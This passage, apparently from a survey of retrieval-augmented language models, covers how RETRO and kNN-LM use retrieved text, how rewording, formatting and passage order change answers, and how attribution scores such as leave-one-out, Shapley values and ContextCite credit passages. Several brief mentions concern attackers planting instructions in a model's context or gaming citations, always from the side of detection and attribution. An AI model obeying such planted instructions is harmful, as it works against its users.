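| Retrieval at test time | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Off | 14.00 |
| Sentence vectors, as in training | 10.87 |
| Sentence vectors, with the top 1,000 results reordered by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

BM25, which scores passages by shared words, lowered perplexity by 17.7% compared with sentence vectors, even though the model had trained with neighbours chosen by sentence vectors. Doostmohammadi and colleagues report the improvement as about 13.7% because they divide the same difference by 14.00, the perplexity without retrieval. Using BM25 only to reorder the vector search's results helped less, because the top 1,000 vector results included only 22.1% of BM25's top four.

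Changing the retriever is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than the correlations, but it changes the neighbours' content as well as their wording. BM25 gives rare words extra weight, and two texts that share a rare name are often about the same person. The vector search was also approximate while the BM25 search was exact, which may account for some of the difference.

Rubin and Berant (2023), in *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, found that a retriever can do better than word matching. Their model predicts long documents, such as books, by retrieving earlier chunks of the same document. They trained one retriever to pick chunks that share words with the current and next chunks, and another to pick chunks that make the next chunk more probable according to a separate language model. On a collection of books, perplexity was 14.60 for a RETRO-style model using BM25, 14.32 with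 the first retriever, and 13.91 with the second. The second retriever also did best on scientific papers and another set of books, and tied with BM25 on code.

Rubin and Berant's second retriever, which they call semantic, found chunks that shared more words with the next chunk than those found by the word-matching retriever. BM25 supplied the candidates during training, which may have favoured chunks with more shared words. Still, the result suggests that shared words and useful content often occur together in natural text, so choosing a better retriever does not separate them.

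### Training with limited overlap

These experiments measured what models used after training. A model might rely on shared words because it saw so many of them during training, and could perhaps learn to use meaning if it had fewer phrases to copy during training.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added RETRO's retrieval to a GPT model with 345 million parameters. They trained ten versions, each with a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk used to retrieve it. For each chunk, they retrieved 20 neighbours, discarded those above the cap and gave the model up to two of the rest. All versions received ordinary neighbours at test time.

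After 4,000 training steps, perplexity was about the same for every cap up to "fewer than 32 tokens" and fell sharply with looser caps. With more training, the versions with looser caps all reached a similar perplexity, as low as 5.6, though the one limited to fewer than 38 shared tokens took longer. The rest stayed at 10 or above. Overlap therefore seems to determine whether the model learns to use its neighbours and how quickly, but beyond a certain point, more overlap in training did not make the final model much better.

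The caps also removed neighbours that were similar in content. When too few neighbours passed the cap, the researchers filled the gap with zeros, so versions with tight caps may have received less retrieved text as well as less overlap. Those versions may have learned to ignore neighbours that were seldom relevant, as some chatbots learned to ignore exemplars.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced part of the retrieved text with a paraphrase of the chunk used for the search. Models reached their best perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000, and the version capped at fewer than 32 tokens now learned to use retrieval. Versions with loose caps also learned faster, although the paraphrases added little to the overlap in their data. The researchers conclude that the number of shared words is "not the full story". The best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1, perhaps because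 the paraphrases made the training data noisier and less varied.

They also gave the models some training in following instructions, then tested them on Natural Questions, supplying the passages for each question as neighbours. In the runs with paraphrases, the version capped at fewer than 25 tokens answered 5.3% of questions correctly after 7,000 steps, while those with looser caps answered about 11%. Both scores are low, but they show that learning to use neighbours for prediction also helped the models answer questions.

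Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, went further by using only paraphrases as the retrieved text. They had a language model rewrite 400 million words from Wikipedia's most visited articles, then trained small models of up to 98 million parameters to fill in missing words in the original text, with the complete paraphrase as the retrieved item. The paraphrases were close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between their sentence vectors (1 means identical direction), but shared few phrases with them. Their BLEU score, which measures shared words and short sequences, was 13%, or 7% without names and digits.

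Samuel and colleagues tested the models mostly with retrieval removed, to see what the models had stored in their weights. The 98-million-parameter model scored 41.5 on one set of factual statements, compared with 53.6 for the same model trained without retrieval. Replacing a quarter of the paraphrases with random text during training raised the score to 48.3, and replacing half raised it to 49.1. The models evidently stored fewer facts when they could get them from the paraphrase.

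A model can therefore learn to rely on text that seldom repeats the original's phrasing. It may still copy single words, because a good paraphrase keeps most names and dates, which are often the words a factual statement is missing. But to find a missing name, the model has to work out which part of a differently worded passage corresponds to the gap, which takes more than continuing a shared phrase. Samuel and colleagues' models may have learned to use such passages because their retrieved neighbours were always relevant unless the researchers deliberately added noise, whereas Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann's low-overlap neighbours came from an ordinary search.

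### Reading off a neighbour's share in kNN-LM

In kNN-LM, unlike RETRO, the formula for each token's probability shows how much the stored text contributed. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, run a trained language model over a collection of text and store one entry for every token. The entry's key, k_i, is the model's vector for the words before the token, and its value, v_i, is the token itself. To predict the next token after a text x, the system computes the vector f(x), finds the stored keys closest to it and gives each of their tokens a weight:

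p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ_i 1[y = v_i] exp(−d(k_i, f(x)))

Here d is the squared distance, and 1[y = v_i] is 1 if the neighbour's token is y and 0 otherwise. The final probability is p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours per token and found that λ = 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training.

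Suppose the text so far is "keepers first lit the lighthouse in", "1874" is a single token, and the system retrieves only three neighbours. The language model alone gives "1874" a probability of 0.40.

| Source | Stored next token | Squared distance | Weight in p_kNN | Contribution to "1874" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 1874 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.166 |
| Neighbour 2 | 1902 | 2 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Neighbour 3 | 1874 | 3 | 0.090 | 0.023 |
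| Language model | – | – | – | 0.300 |
| Total | | | | 0.489 |

Neighbour 1 supplies 34% of the final probability, neighbour 3 supplies 5% and the language model supplies 61%. These shares are exact, but they don't explain the 0.300, which comes from the network's weights. In Khandelwal and colleagues' main experiment, the stored text was the model's training text. The sentence behind neighbour 1 could therefore have influenced the answer through both the store and training, but the formula shows only the store's influence. The network also determines which neighbours the system finds, because its vectors serve as the keys and the query.

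A neighbour's share also differs from the effect of deleting it. Without neighbour 1, the other two weights increase so that they still sum to 1, and the total falls to 0.367. That is a drop of 0.122, less than neighbour 1's share of 0.166. Neighbour 2 has no share in "1874", but deleting it would raise the total to 0.55.

The store can raise the probability only of tokens that it contains, so any benefit from retrieval falls on words that the neighbours share with the text, though the words before them can differ. "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have similar vectors, and Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that recognising this similarity is easier than predicting the title that follows. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how much shared phrases matter by removing stored text that had eight or more consecutive words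 in common with the test text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this reduced the improvement in perplexity from retrieval by about three quarters, from 2.53 to 0.60. On a collection of books, where such repetition is rarer, it reduced the improvement by only 15%, from 7.02 to 5.98.

Stored text can also help with grammar. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) tests whether models can handle grammatical contrasts. In its larger-scale model, adding kNN-LM retrieval raised accuracy on relative clauses from 65% to 84%.

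### From predicting text to answering questions

Perplexity averages over every token, so large gains on a few tokens can outweigh small losses on many. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), retrieval lowered a small GPT-2 model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but improved only 42% of individual predictions. When the models wrote continuations, human judges preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. Retrieval also became less reliable as the continuation grew longer, possibly because the search queries now came from the model's own writing.

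Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, also found that better prediction need not bring better answers. Adding a store of Wikipedia, news and reviews to Llama-3-8B lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.70 to 9.32, but its score on HotpotQA fell slightly, from 25.1 to 24.5. When they made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, the perplexity of the answers on Natural Questions fell from 112.56 to 8.91, but the model still scored only 46.4 out of 100. Other neighbours could still favour a wrong answer, and kNN-LM cannot combine facts from two neighbours.

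RETRO can also use its neighbours to answer questions. Borgeaud and colleagues' largest model answered 45.5% of Natural Questions correctly after further training with 20 passages per question, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) reports that RETRO did much better than a standard GPT model on tasks that require knowledge and about as well on others. A model whose text prediction improves mostly through copying can therefore still be useful for answering questions, particularly when the answer is a phrase in the passage.

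Most current systems put passages in the prompt instead, and their models may have been trained to follow instructions about them. Even *InstructRetro* (2023), which covers a later model in the RETRO line, describes switching off the retrieval encoder while training the model to follow instructions, then placing retrieved passages in the prompt for later tasks.

Lower loss doesn't reliably mean better answers when passages are placed in the prompt, either. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* tests models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters with five passages in the prompt. Retrieval improved the perplexity of the correct answer most in small models, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions most in large ones. A passage can lower the loss by making the right answer more probable, even if a wrong answer remains more probable still. The finding that RETRO relies on shared words therefore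 applies to how it predicts text. To learn whether prompted models also rely on shared words when they answer questions, researchers have to reword the passages and compare the answers.

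## Rewording, reformatting and reordering passages

Suppose a passage says that keepers first lit a lighthouse in 1874. An experimenter can keep this fact but change its presentation, for example by writing that the light "entered service in 1874", putting the sentence in a table, or moving the passage from first to fifth in the prompt. If the answer changes, and would not have changed on a second run with the original prompt, then the wording, format or position affected it. In that case, the passage's content alone does not fully explain the answer.

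As with edited facts, an unchanged answer may simply have come from memory.

### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

The test works only if both versions say the same thing. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used two automatic checks. First, a language model judged whether the original and the rewrite each followed from the other. Both directions are necessary because a rewrite that drops a fact still follows from the original. Second, a program checked that the correct answer still appeared in the same words. Without this check, a model could seem to fail only because it copied a rewrite that shortened "President Roosevelt" to "Roosevelt".

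Yang and colleagues discarded any pair that failed either check, because a changed answer might then reflect changed content. Of the 100,000 question-passage pairs they started with, 98,714 remained for changes of format but only 79,203 for changes of style. The style results therefore leave out many passages that were hard to rewrite faithfully.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a language model find pairs of web documents that supported the same fact, and required an exact quotation from each. A person reviewed 113 of these pairs and found that ten did not support the same fact, typically because the quotations only shared a topic. Reordering sentences causes a different problem. The passage still contains every original sentence, but a reader may no longer be able to tell what "it" refers to.

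### Style, source, logic, format and metadata

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, half of which Mistral-7B could answer without a passage, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. The model had to extract a short answer from the passage. They made five kinds of change:

- For style, a language model rewrote the passage in simpler or more academic language.
- For source, either a larger language model or the model under test paraphrased the passage.
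- For logic, they reversed the sentences, shuffled them or used an order chosen by a language model.
- For format, they put the passage into JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown, which are common ways of marking up text and data.
- For metadata, they added a date from before or after the end of the model's training data, or a made-up Wikipedia or Twitter address.

Their robustness rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer is correct with both versions or incorrect with both:

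RR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[Y(y_i) = Y(ŷ_i)]

Here y_i is the output with the original passage and ŷ_i is the output with the changed one. Y is 1 if the output contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so two different wrong answers count as no change. A change is either a loss, where a right answer became wrong, or a win, where a wrong answer became right.

The table gives losses and wins in per cent for passages that contained the answer, on questions that the model could also answer unaided.

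| Change | Mistral-7B, losses | Mistral-7B, wins | Llama-3.1-8B, losses | Llama-3.1-8B, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler style | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| More complex style | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Paraphrase by a larger model | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Paraphrase by the same model | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Sentences reversed | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
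| Sentences in a model's order | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| JSON | 8.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| HTML | 9.3 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| YAML | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Markdown | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Earlier date | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Later date | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia address | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Twitter address | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Formatting passages as HTML did the most harm, lowering Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 55.8%, while Markdown raised it to 67.0%. Rewriting passages in simpler language changed whether Mistral answered correctly in 15% of cases, but its accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.4% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

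Already knowing the answer does not seem to have made the models more robust. They were less accurate on questions they could not answer unaided, but their robustness rates were similar. With HTML, for example, Mistral's robustness rate was 87.4% on these questions and 87.0% on the ones it could answer.

Some of the changes may be chance, since a model can answer differently when it reads the same passage twice. Chance should produce about as many wins as losses, so it can't explain the results for HTML. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that chance may explain much of the effect of metadata. They collected pairs on which both small models had changed between right and wrong. In later results on these pairs, Llama still changed on 90% of the style pairs and 76% of the format pairs, but on only 6% of the metadata pairs.

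Yang and colleagues also ran six larger models on this collection, including GPT-4o, which had a robustness rate of 89% when the passage carried a Twitter address. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 93.6% and 96.5% on the five kinds of change, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, scored only 83.3% to 87.5%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the researchers had picked the pairs for their difficulty. They also trained Llama further to prefer the correct answer with both versions of a passage, which raised its robustness to style from 87.5% to 94.5% on a separate set of web documents.

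### New wording or a missing answer

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed passages in two ways. They either had a language model translate the passage into another language and back, which changed the wording but was meant to keep the answer, or deleted only the words or sentence containing the answer. They also tried passages returned by real retrievers. Their 6,000 test questions came from company filings, economic surveys and reports on American housing programmes, partly because models are less likely to have memorised such material.

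Nine models scored between 0.36 and 0.51 for robustness to changed documents, and between 0.55 and 0.65 for robustness to changed questions. Every kind of document change lowered the score compared with the original passage. The document score covers both rewording the document and removing the answer, so a low score does not mean that a model depends on wording.

The scoring rule makes the removal results hard to interpret. If a model could answer a question without any passage, Zeng and colleagues expected it to still answer correctly after they deleted the answer from the passage. But their prompt told the model to answer strictly from the passages, and to reply "no such info" if they were unrelated to the question, so a model could lose points for following the prompt. Canedo's experiments with knowledge graphs showed that such instructions can strongly suppress answers from memory.

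### When two passages disagree

When two passages disagree, their form could also affect which one the model's answer follows. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing for yes or no. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and told it to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

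Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. As a control, they made a trivial edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. They also prompted the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, but the ratings had little relation to the win rates, so they did not show what influenced the models' answers.

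In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave language models two passages for each question, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. They matched the average lengths of the two kinds of passage, randomised their order and kept only questions for which exactly one passage led the model to the correct answer. The table shows each model's accuracy on Natural Questions when it received both passages and had written the generated one itself.

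| Model | Only the generated passage was right | Only the retrieved passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% |

The models had answered every question in the right-hand column correctly when given only the retrieved passage. They also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

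The preference for generated passages remained even when they contradicted the model's unaided answer. Confirmation bias therefore can't fully explain it, although a passage written by a model is likely to agree with its memory. Tan and colleagues give two other reasons. The generated passages resembled the question more closely than the retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding about relevance. The retrieved passages were also less complete, because the retrieval system had cut articles into pieces of about 100 words.

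The two passages in this experiment contained different answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of machine-written wording. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases isolate it better because they kept the content the same, and they raised accuracy by only about half a point for Mistral and two points for Llama. Machine-written wording alone may therefore matter little, although those passages had no competing passage, and a small advantage could matter more when passages compete.

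The models in these two experiments date from 2023, and newer ones may respond to such cues differently. Selvam and Ghosh cite a 2026 experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which the type of source still influenced models when facts conflicted.

### When form is evidence

Yang and colleagues call the features they changed "spurious" and treat a response to them as a weakness. Wan and colleagues regard it as a shortcoming that models ignore references and a neutral tone, because people use these to judge credibility. The two positions are compatible because the tasks differ. File format does not affect which words answer the question when a model extracts an answer from one passage, but a date, a publisher or a list of references can be evidence when it has to decide which of two passages to believe.

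Yang and colleagues treat dates as irrelevant because, as they acknowledge, their questions generally do not depend on time. A passage's date should affect the answer if a user asks who runs the lighthouse now, but it should matter much less if the user asks when keepers first lit it. An experimenter could ask both questions with the same pair of passages. A model that uses dates sensibly would favour the newer passage more strongly on the first question.

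A cue is useful only if it tends to accompany accurate text, and most of these cues are easy to fake. Anyone can add invented references to a web page or plant words that attract citations. A model that ignores references it cannot check may be harder to fool, even if people find a page with references more credible. The opening line in Wan and colleagues' experiment is easier to judge because it gave no reason to believe the page, so models should not have been more inclined to agree with the page.

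When a model relies on a passage's form, even sensibly, the passage's content explains less of the answer. If the model uses the newer of two passages because of its date, quoting only the fact that passage states leaves out why the model used it.

### The order of passages

Many experiments on order put one relevant passage among irrelevant ones and vary its position. They often report large effects, with models missing information in the middle of the prompt, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with the passages retrievers return.

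In their controlled tests, accuracy varied by up to five percentage points with the position of the relevant passage. For example, when given five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 80.8% of the time if the relevant one came first, 79.0% if it came second and 82.7% if it came last. The other four passages were irrelevant and unlikely to mislead the model.

Real retrievers also return passages that look relevant but lack the answer. To measure how misleading a passage p was for a question q, the researchers told a model to answer from it or abstain, and calculated

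DE_q(p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

An irrelevant passage counted as a hard distractor if its score was above 0.8. Dense retrievers put at least one among their top ten results for over 60% of questions, and better retrievers returned more misleading ones. In the controlled tests, hard distractors did more harm in the positions where relevant passages helped most. Adding one lowered Qwen's accuracy by about six points when it was the third of five passages and by about seven when it was last.

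Passage order matters less with real retrieval than in controlled tests because the highest-ranked passages usually include both the relevant passages and the most misleading ones. Moving them all to the positions the model favours has effects that largely cancel out. With the top five retrieved passages, Qwen's accuracy was 68.5% in the retriever's order, 71.3% in reverse, 71.0% in random order and 71.7% in the order the controlled tests had suggested was best. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was between 74.3% and 75.5% in every order. For both models, no order differed significantly from random order.

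Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models between 5 and 100 retrieved passages in the retriever's order, in reverse and shuffled. Average accuracy was similar in all three. For each question and number of passages, they also calculated order robustness as 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of correctness across the three orders. The score is 1 if the model is right in all three orders or wrong in all three, and about 0.06 if one result differs from the other two (σ ≈ 0.47). An average score of 0.9 therefore means that order affected whether the model was right in roughly 11% of cases. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 0.9, and every model scored above 0.8.

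Cao and colleagues found that picking the best of the three answers to each question, one from each passage order, would raise accuracy considerably. They concluded that each question has its own best order. But picking the best of three answers would raise accuracy even if the differences between them were random. Repeating each order several times would show whether a particular order reliably helps a particular question.

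An answer's position within a passage can also affect whether the retriever finds that passage. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares versions of one retriever trained on data with answers in different parts of the passage, using the same generator throughout. The generator's accuracy depended on where in the passage the answer lay, in line with each retriever's training. When the generator received one passage, balanced training data reduced an index of this dependence to 0.104, from 0.448 for the worst of the unbalanced retrievers. Experiments that only rearrange passages already in the prompt would not detect this effect.

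### Order and layout in agentic search

Selvam and Ghosh tested order and layout together in a more realistic setting. They let GPT-5.4 search the web to answer 130 everyday questions, such as how long a passport must remain valid for travel, and it completed 129. It cited 85.1% of the documents ranked first in its search results and 42.8% of those ranked fifth. But search engines put better documents first, so the gap does not show how much position itself matters.

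To find out, they selected 113 pairs of documents that the same search had returned and that appeared to support the same fact. They froze the record of each search, changed only the order of the two documents or the text of one of them, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. Placing a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effect was exactly zero. Most of the raw gap is therefore probably due to which documents rank highly rather than to their position itself, although these experiments moved each document only relative to one competitor.

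In the layout test, a language model wrote two versions of the chosen document from the same facts. One was continuous prose, and the other used headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one passport example, GPT-5.4 never cited the prose version but cited the structured version three times in one document order and four times in the other.

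The answers did not contain more citations overall, and the competing document was not cited less, so the extra citations seem to have replaced citations of other sources. The effect of structure on whether GPT-5.4 cited the document at all was less certain, with an estimated rise of 4.5 points and an interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

Layout may not be the only cause, because the two versions also differed in wording. Selvam and Ghosh turned each sentence of the prose version into a list item on its own line, without changing a word. This raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points across all pairs, but on a subset that they ran twice, the effect was negative both times. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, in which six models chose between two constructed documents and formatting alone mattered little. The evidence that a structured rewrite attracts citations is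 therefore better than the evidence that lists or headings alone do.

Selvam and Ghosh measured chance variation by regenerating some answers with nothing changed. In 15% of cases, GPT-5.4 cited the document in one run but not in the other, and the number of citations was the same only 61.7% of the time. They estimate that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variation in the effects they measured from single answers. Averaging several answers for each version of a passage would reduce it but require more runs.

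## Scoring how much each passage contributed

Regenerating an answer after every change to the passages takes time, and the answer can vary by chance even when nothing has changed. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the model's original answer. They delete one passage at a time, run the model on the rest, and score the deleted passage by how probable the original answer is without it.

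### The leave-one-out score

For a fixed output y, the leave-one-out score of a passage d is

LOO(d) = (1/|y|) [log p(y|x, D) − log p(y|x, D∖{d})]

Here x is the question, D is the set of retrieved passages, and D∖{d} is the same set without passage d. Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in the output, makes scores comparable between short and long outputs. The score is positive if the output becomes less probable without d, and negative if it becomes more probable.

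The score takes little compute because the answer y stays fixed. A model generates an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer in a single run. Scoring k passages takes k + 1 runs, one with all the passages and one for each passage deleted, and these runs can be done in parallel. The calculation involves no random sampling.

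Suppose that only passage A gives the year of the lighthouse, and that "1874" is a single token. If the probability of "1874" is 0.9 with all the passages and 0.2 without A, A's score is log 0.9 − log 0.2, or 1.50. If deleting passage C leaves the probability at 0.9, C's score is 0.

A relevant passage can score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a function works in an older version of a programming library. Such scores are therefore a poor guide to where an answer came from. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out identified the source with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

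### Duplicates and complements

In the original lighthouse example, A and B both give the year. Suppose that "1874" has a probability of 0.2 when the model receives neither passage and 0.9 when it receives either or both. Each passage then has a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they raised the probability by 0.7. (This example uses differences in probability, without logarithms, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

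Now suppose that A says keepers first lit the lamp in the year the harbour opened, and B says the harbour opened in 1874. The model needs both passages, so the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise. Each passage has a leave-one-out score of 0.7, so the scores add up to 1.4, twice the passages' combined effect.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the combined effect exactly. It considers every order in which the passages could join the prompt and averages the change that each passage makes when it joins:

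φ(d) = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] [v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of passages that do not include d, and v(S) is the probability of the fixed answer when the model receives only the passages in S. With duplicates, A raises the probability by 0.7 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. When both passages are needed, A raises the probability by nothing if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its value is again 0.35.

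| Situation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Both needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Separate contributions | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Only A matters | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
| Answer from memory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

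No single score per passage separates all of these situations. Leave-one-out gives duplicates the same zero as passages that made no difference, and it gives A the same 0.7 whether or not A's effect depended on B. Shapley values show that the duplicates had an effect, but they are identical in the first three rows. Telling duplicates from complements matters to someone who wants to correct the answer, because correcting one duplicate may change nothing, while correcting either complement could be enough.

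An experimenter can tell the cases apart by calculating the interaction between the passages. This is the probability with both passages, minus the probabilities with each alone, plus the probability with neither. It is −0.7 for duplicates, +0.7 when both are needed and 0 for separate contributions. The slides for *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a study of such relationships between documents, suggest extending Shapley values to interactions. Real retrieval also produces these cases. Jain and Vedam, for example, found that removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one.

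Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that repetition should not earn credit. Their score, RISE, measures how much information an item provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. Exact duplicates both score zero by design, which stops an attacker from making a planted instruction look important by repeating it. But this also hides the source of a repeated fact. In their example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the researchers want the first person to get the credit, but their formula gives neither person any. The researchers also state that adding a redundant item leaves the other scores unchanged, which cannot be true when the item is a copy, because the original's score would fall to zero.

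Shapley values appeal to people who want to pay publishers for the use of their documents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the relevant properties: the shares add up to the total value, documents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and a document that adds nothing receives nothing. An exact calculation needs a run for every possible set of passages, which is 32 runs for five passages and over a million for 20. The paper therefore proposes an approximation based on clusters of documents.

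*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by changing how it values a set of sources. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the sum, across all points, of the highest rating any source in the set received. Exact Shapley values for such a sum are easy to compute and don't require rerunning the generator. However, the ratings measure support rather than influence on the answer, so a source could get credit for a fact that came from the generator's training.

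### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

*ContextCite* estimates the scores from a fixed number of runs, usually with sentences as the items:

1. It deletes a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and computes the probability p of the fixed output. It does this 32 times or more.
2. It converts each probability to log(p/(1 − p)), known as the logit. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
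3. It fits the equation logit ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i, where v_i is 1 if the run included sentence i and 0 if it did not. The weight w_i is the sentence's score.

The fit uses LASSO, a kind of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which follows the same procedure, explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few sources when generating a given piece of text. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

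In another example, Llama-3-70B had to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It named Steven Wilson. Text about Wilson's 2011 album scored highest (7.96), followed by text about his work with the band (5.17). The question requires both facts.

*ContextCite* tests the accuracy of its scores in two ways. The first deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the output falls. The second checks whether the scores correctly rank the effects of new random deletions. With Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, scores computed from 32 runs of the model matched or beat those based on attention, gradients and text similarity. The method also identified sentences with more influence than those found by a standard approximation of Shapley values, especially with few runs.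 When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the context and the model obeyed it, that instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

A method scores well on these tests by predicting the effects of deletions, so the tests cannot reveal a problem with deletion itself. A linear model also assumes that effects add up. If ContextCite used plain probabilities and all four combinations of A and B, it would give each passage a weight of 0.35 for both duplicates and complements, just as Shapley does. But with both passages present, the fitted line would predict 1.075 for duplicates and 0.725 for complements, while the true value is 0.9 in both cases. *ContextCite* acknowledges that duplicated information could break the linear assumption, and recommends checking the fit on a few held-out deletions.

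### Shortcuts for leave-one-out

Leave-one-out becomes expensive when a large model reads hundreds of sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate its scores with four shortcuts:

- The model stores its computations for the text before the deleted sentence and reuses them. This makes scoring about 1.6 times faster with almost no change in the scores.
- It deletes whole paragraphs first, and then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
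- A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer.
- The smaller model eliminates low-scoring sentences, and the large model scores the rest.

On HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed scores of its sentences. Sentence scores from models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated with those from Llama 70B at 0.94 and 0.88. With the shortcuts combined, scoring was more than 300 times faster and could take one thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer.

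The shortcuts work less well in some cases, which these averages don't show. If a paragraph states a fact twice, deleting the paragraph has a large effect, but deleting either sentence alone has none, so the second step would not identify either sentence as important. A small model may also depend on a passage for a fact that the large model can produce without it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, look beyond the probability of the words in the answer. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time and compares the model's full probability distribution over possible next tokens before and after. For a sentence c in the context C and an answer with tokens r_1, r_2 and so on, the score is

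JSD(c) = Σ_j JSD(p(r_j|C, x) ‖ p(r_j|C∖{c}, x))

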